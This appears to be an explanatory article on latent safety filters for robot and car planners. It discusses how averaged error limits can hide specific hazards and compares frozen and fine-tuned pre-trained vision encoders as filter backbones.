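The last column covers the runs in which the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

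The classifiers refused a fraction of safe actions far smaller than the overlap, because they can separate actions within a cell. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, it fell to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37, and with a cell for every recorded action it would be zero. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders with the same cell size, but it doesn't predict how many actions a trained filter will refuse.

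The same small classifier's performance depends on more than the information in its input. It rejected 26% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder. The encoder had probably arranged the information so that a small network could use it more easily.

### Why an average guarantee can hide a hazard

To test whether each latent encoded the block's position, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in where the block was, which made the same proposed action unsafe in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made exactly one mistake in every pair, as expected from the two-line proof for identical latents. The filter decided correctly in both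 scenes of 10% of the pairs with the jointly trained latent and 86% with the separate encoder.

The images did show the block, so the planner's encoder must have discarded it. The planner used Toso and colleagues' world model, including their training on reconstructed actions. Discarding the block doesn't contradict their theorem, because no action in the maze can move it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little, but the results cover only one weighting of the two objectives.

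The planner's latent nevertheless met the 2% limit, because the limit applies to all unsafe actions together. If 900 of 1,000 unsafe actions involve a wall and 100 involve the block, a filter can accept 3 of the wall actions and 15 of the block actions and still accept only 1.8% overall. Its low error rate near the walls offsets its 15% error rate near the block.

An engineer could calibrate the filter on block collisions alone to get a 2% limit for that hazard. But if the filter can't distinguish the two scenes in a pair, accepting only 2% of the unsafe scenes means also refusing 98% of their safe counterparts. Calibration can trade one kind of mistake for the other, but reducing the total number of mistakes requires a different latent.

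The results come from one maze and one world model, and each of the first two latents comes from a single training run. The 2% limit applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to actions proposed by a planner for future work.

The separate encoder also had wall contacts in more runs (6%) than the planner's latent (1%) or the jointly trained one (none). This may be partly because the other two filters stopped the ball for good in 61% and 68% of the runs with a reachable goal, and a ball at rest can't hit a wall. A filter with access to the true state stopped the ball as often as the separate encoder did (22%) and had wall contacts in 3% of runs. With 150 runs, the difference between 3% and 6% is four or five contacts, too few to show that the separate encoder is worse near walls.

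### Pre-trained vision networks

Engineers can start from a vision network already trained on millions of images instead of training a safety encoder from scratch. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* compares five such encoders in simulation, both *frozen* (left unchanged) and *fine-tuned* (adjusted while the filter trains). DINOv2's summary vector gave the most consistent results. The table shows the average number of time steps the robot spent in failure per run, with the share of runs that reached the goal in brackets.

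| Task | No filter | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | 4.98 (36%) | 1.28 (34%) | 0.42 (44%) |
| Car avoids two obstacles, camera overhead | 8.18 (98%) | 4.96 (98%) | 0.60 (98%) |
| Car avoids hazards, camera on board | 61.06 (100%) | 48.62 (44%) | 30.68 (26%) |

Fine-tuning reduced failures in 16 of 18 comparisons across encoders and tasks. With a frozen encoder, the filter can use only the information that earlier training preserved, and frozen general-purpose encoders did no better than encoders trained for the task. Even with fine-tuning, the car in the last row reached its goal in only a quarter of runs and still spent half as much time in failure as it did without a filter.

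Fine-tuning also changes the latents, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer works with the new encoder. Retraining a world model took one to two days per encoder and task. Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder for the filter alone avoids this retraining because the planner can keep the original, as in the third maze design.

A latent that makes failures easy to recognise may still be a poor basis for a filter. DINOv2's full set of image patches gave some of the best failure classifiers, but filters built on it did not have the fewest failures in any of the three tasks. This resembles the bottle of rice, where spills could be recognised almost perfectly from camera images but were predicted badly.

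The recordings may also lack the comparisons that a filter needs. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* tested four frozen encoders on recordings of simulated car accidents. Filters trained with two barrier-based methods recognised at most 54% of unsafe actions. They did no better when given the true positions and speeds of all the vehicles, so the encoders weren't the main obstacle.

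A third method learns directly to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The version that recognised the most unsafe actions caught 92% of them, but it accepted only 27% of the safe ones. In the barrier-based filters, the proposed action had almost no influence on whether the barrier condition held. One likely reason is that the recordings contain only one action for each situation, so they never show a safe and an unsafe action from the same state.
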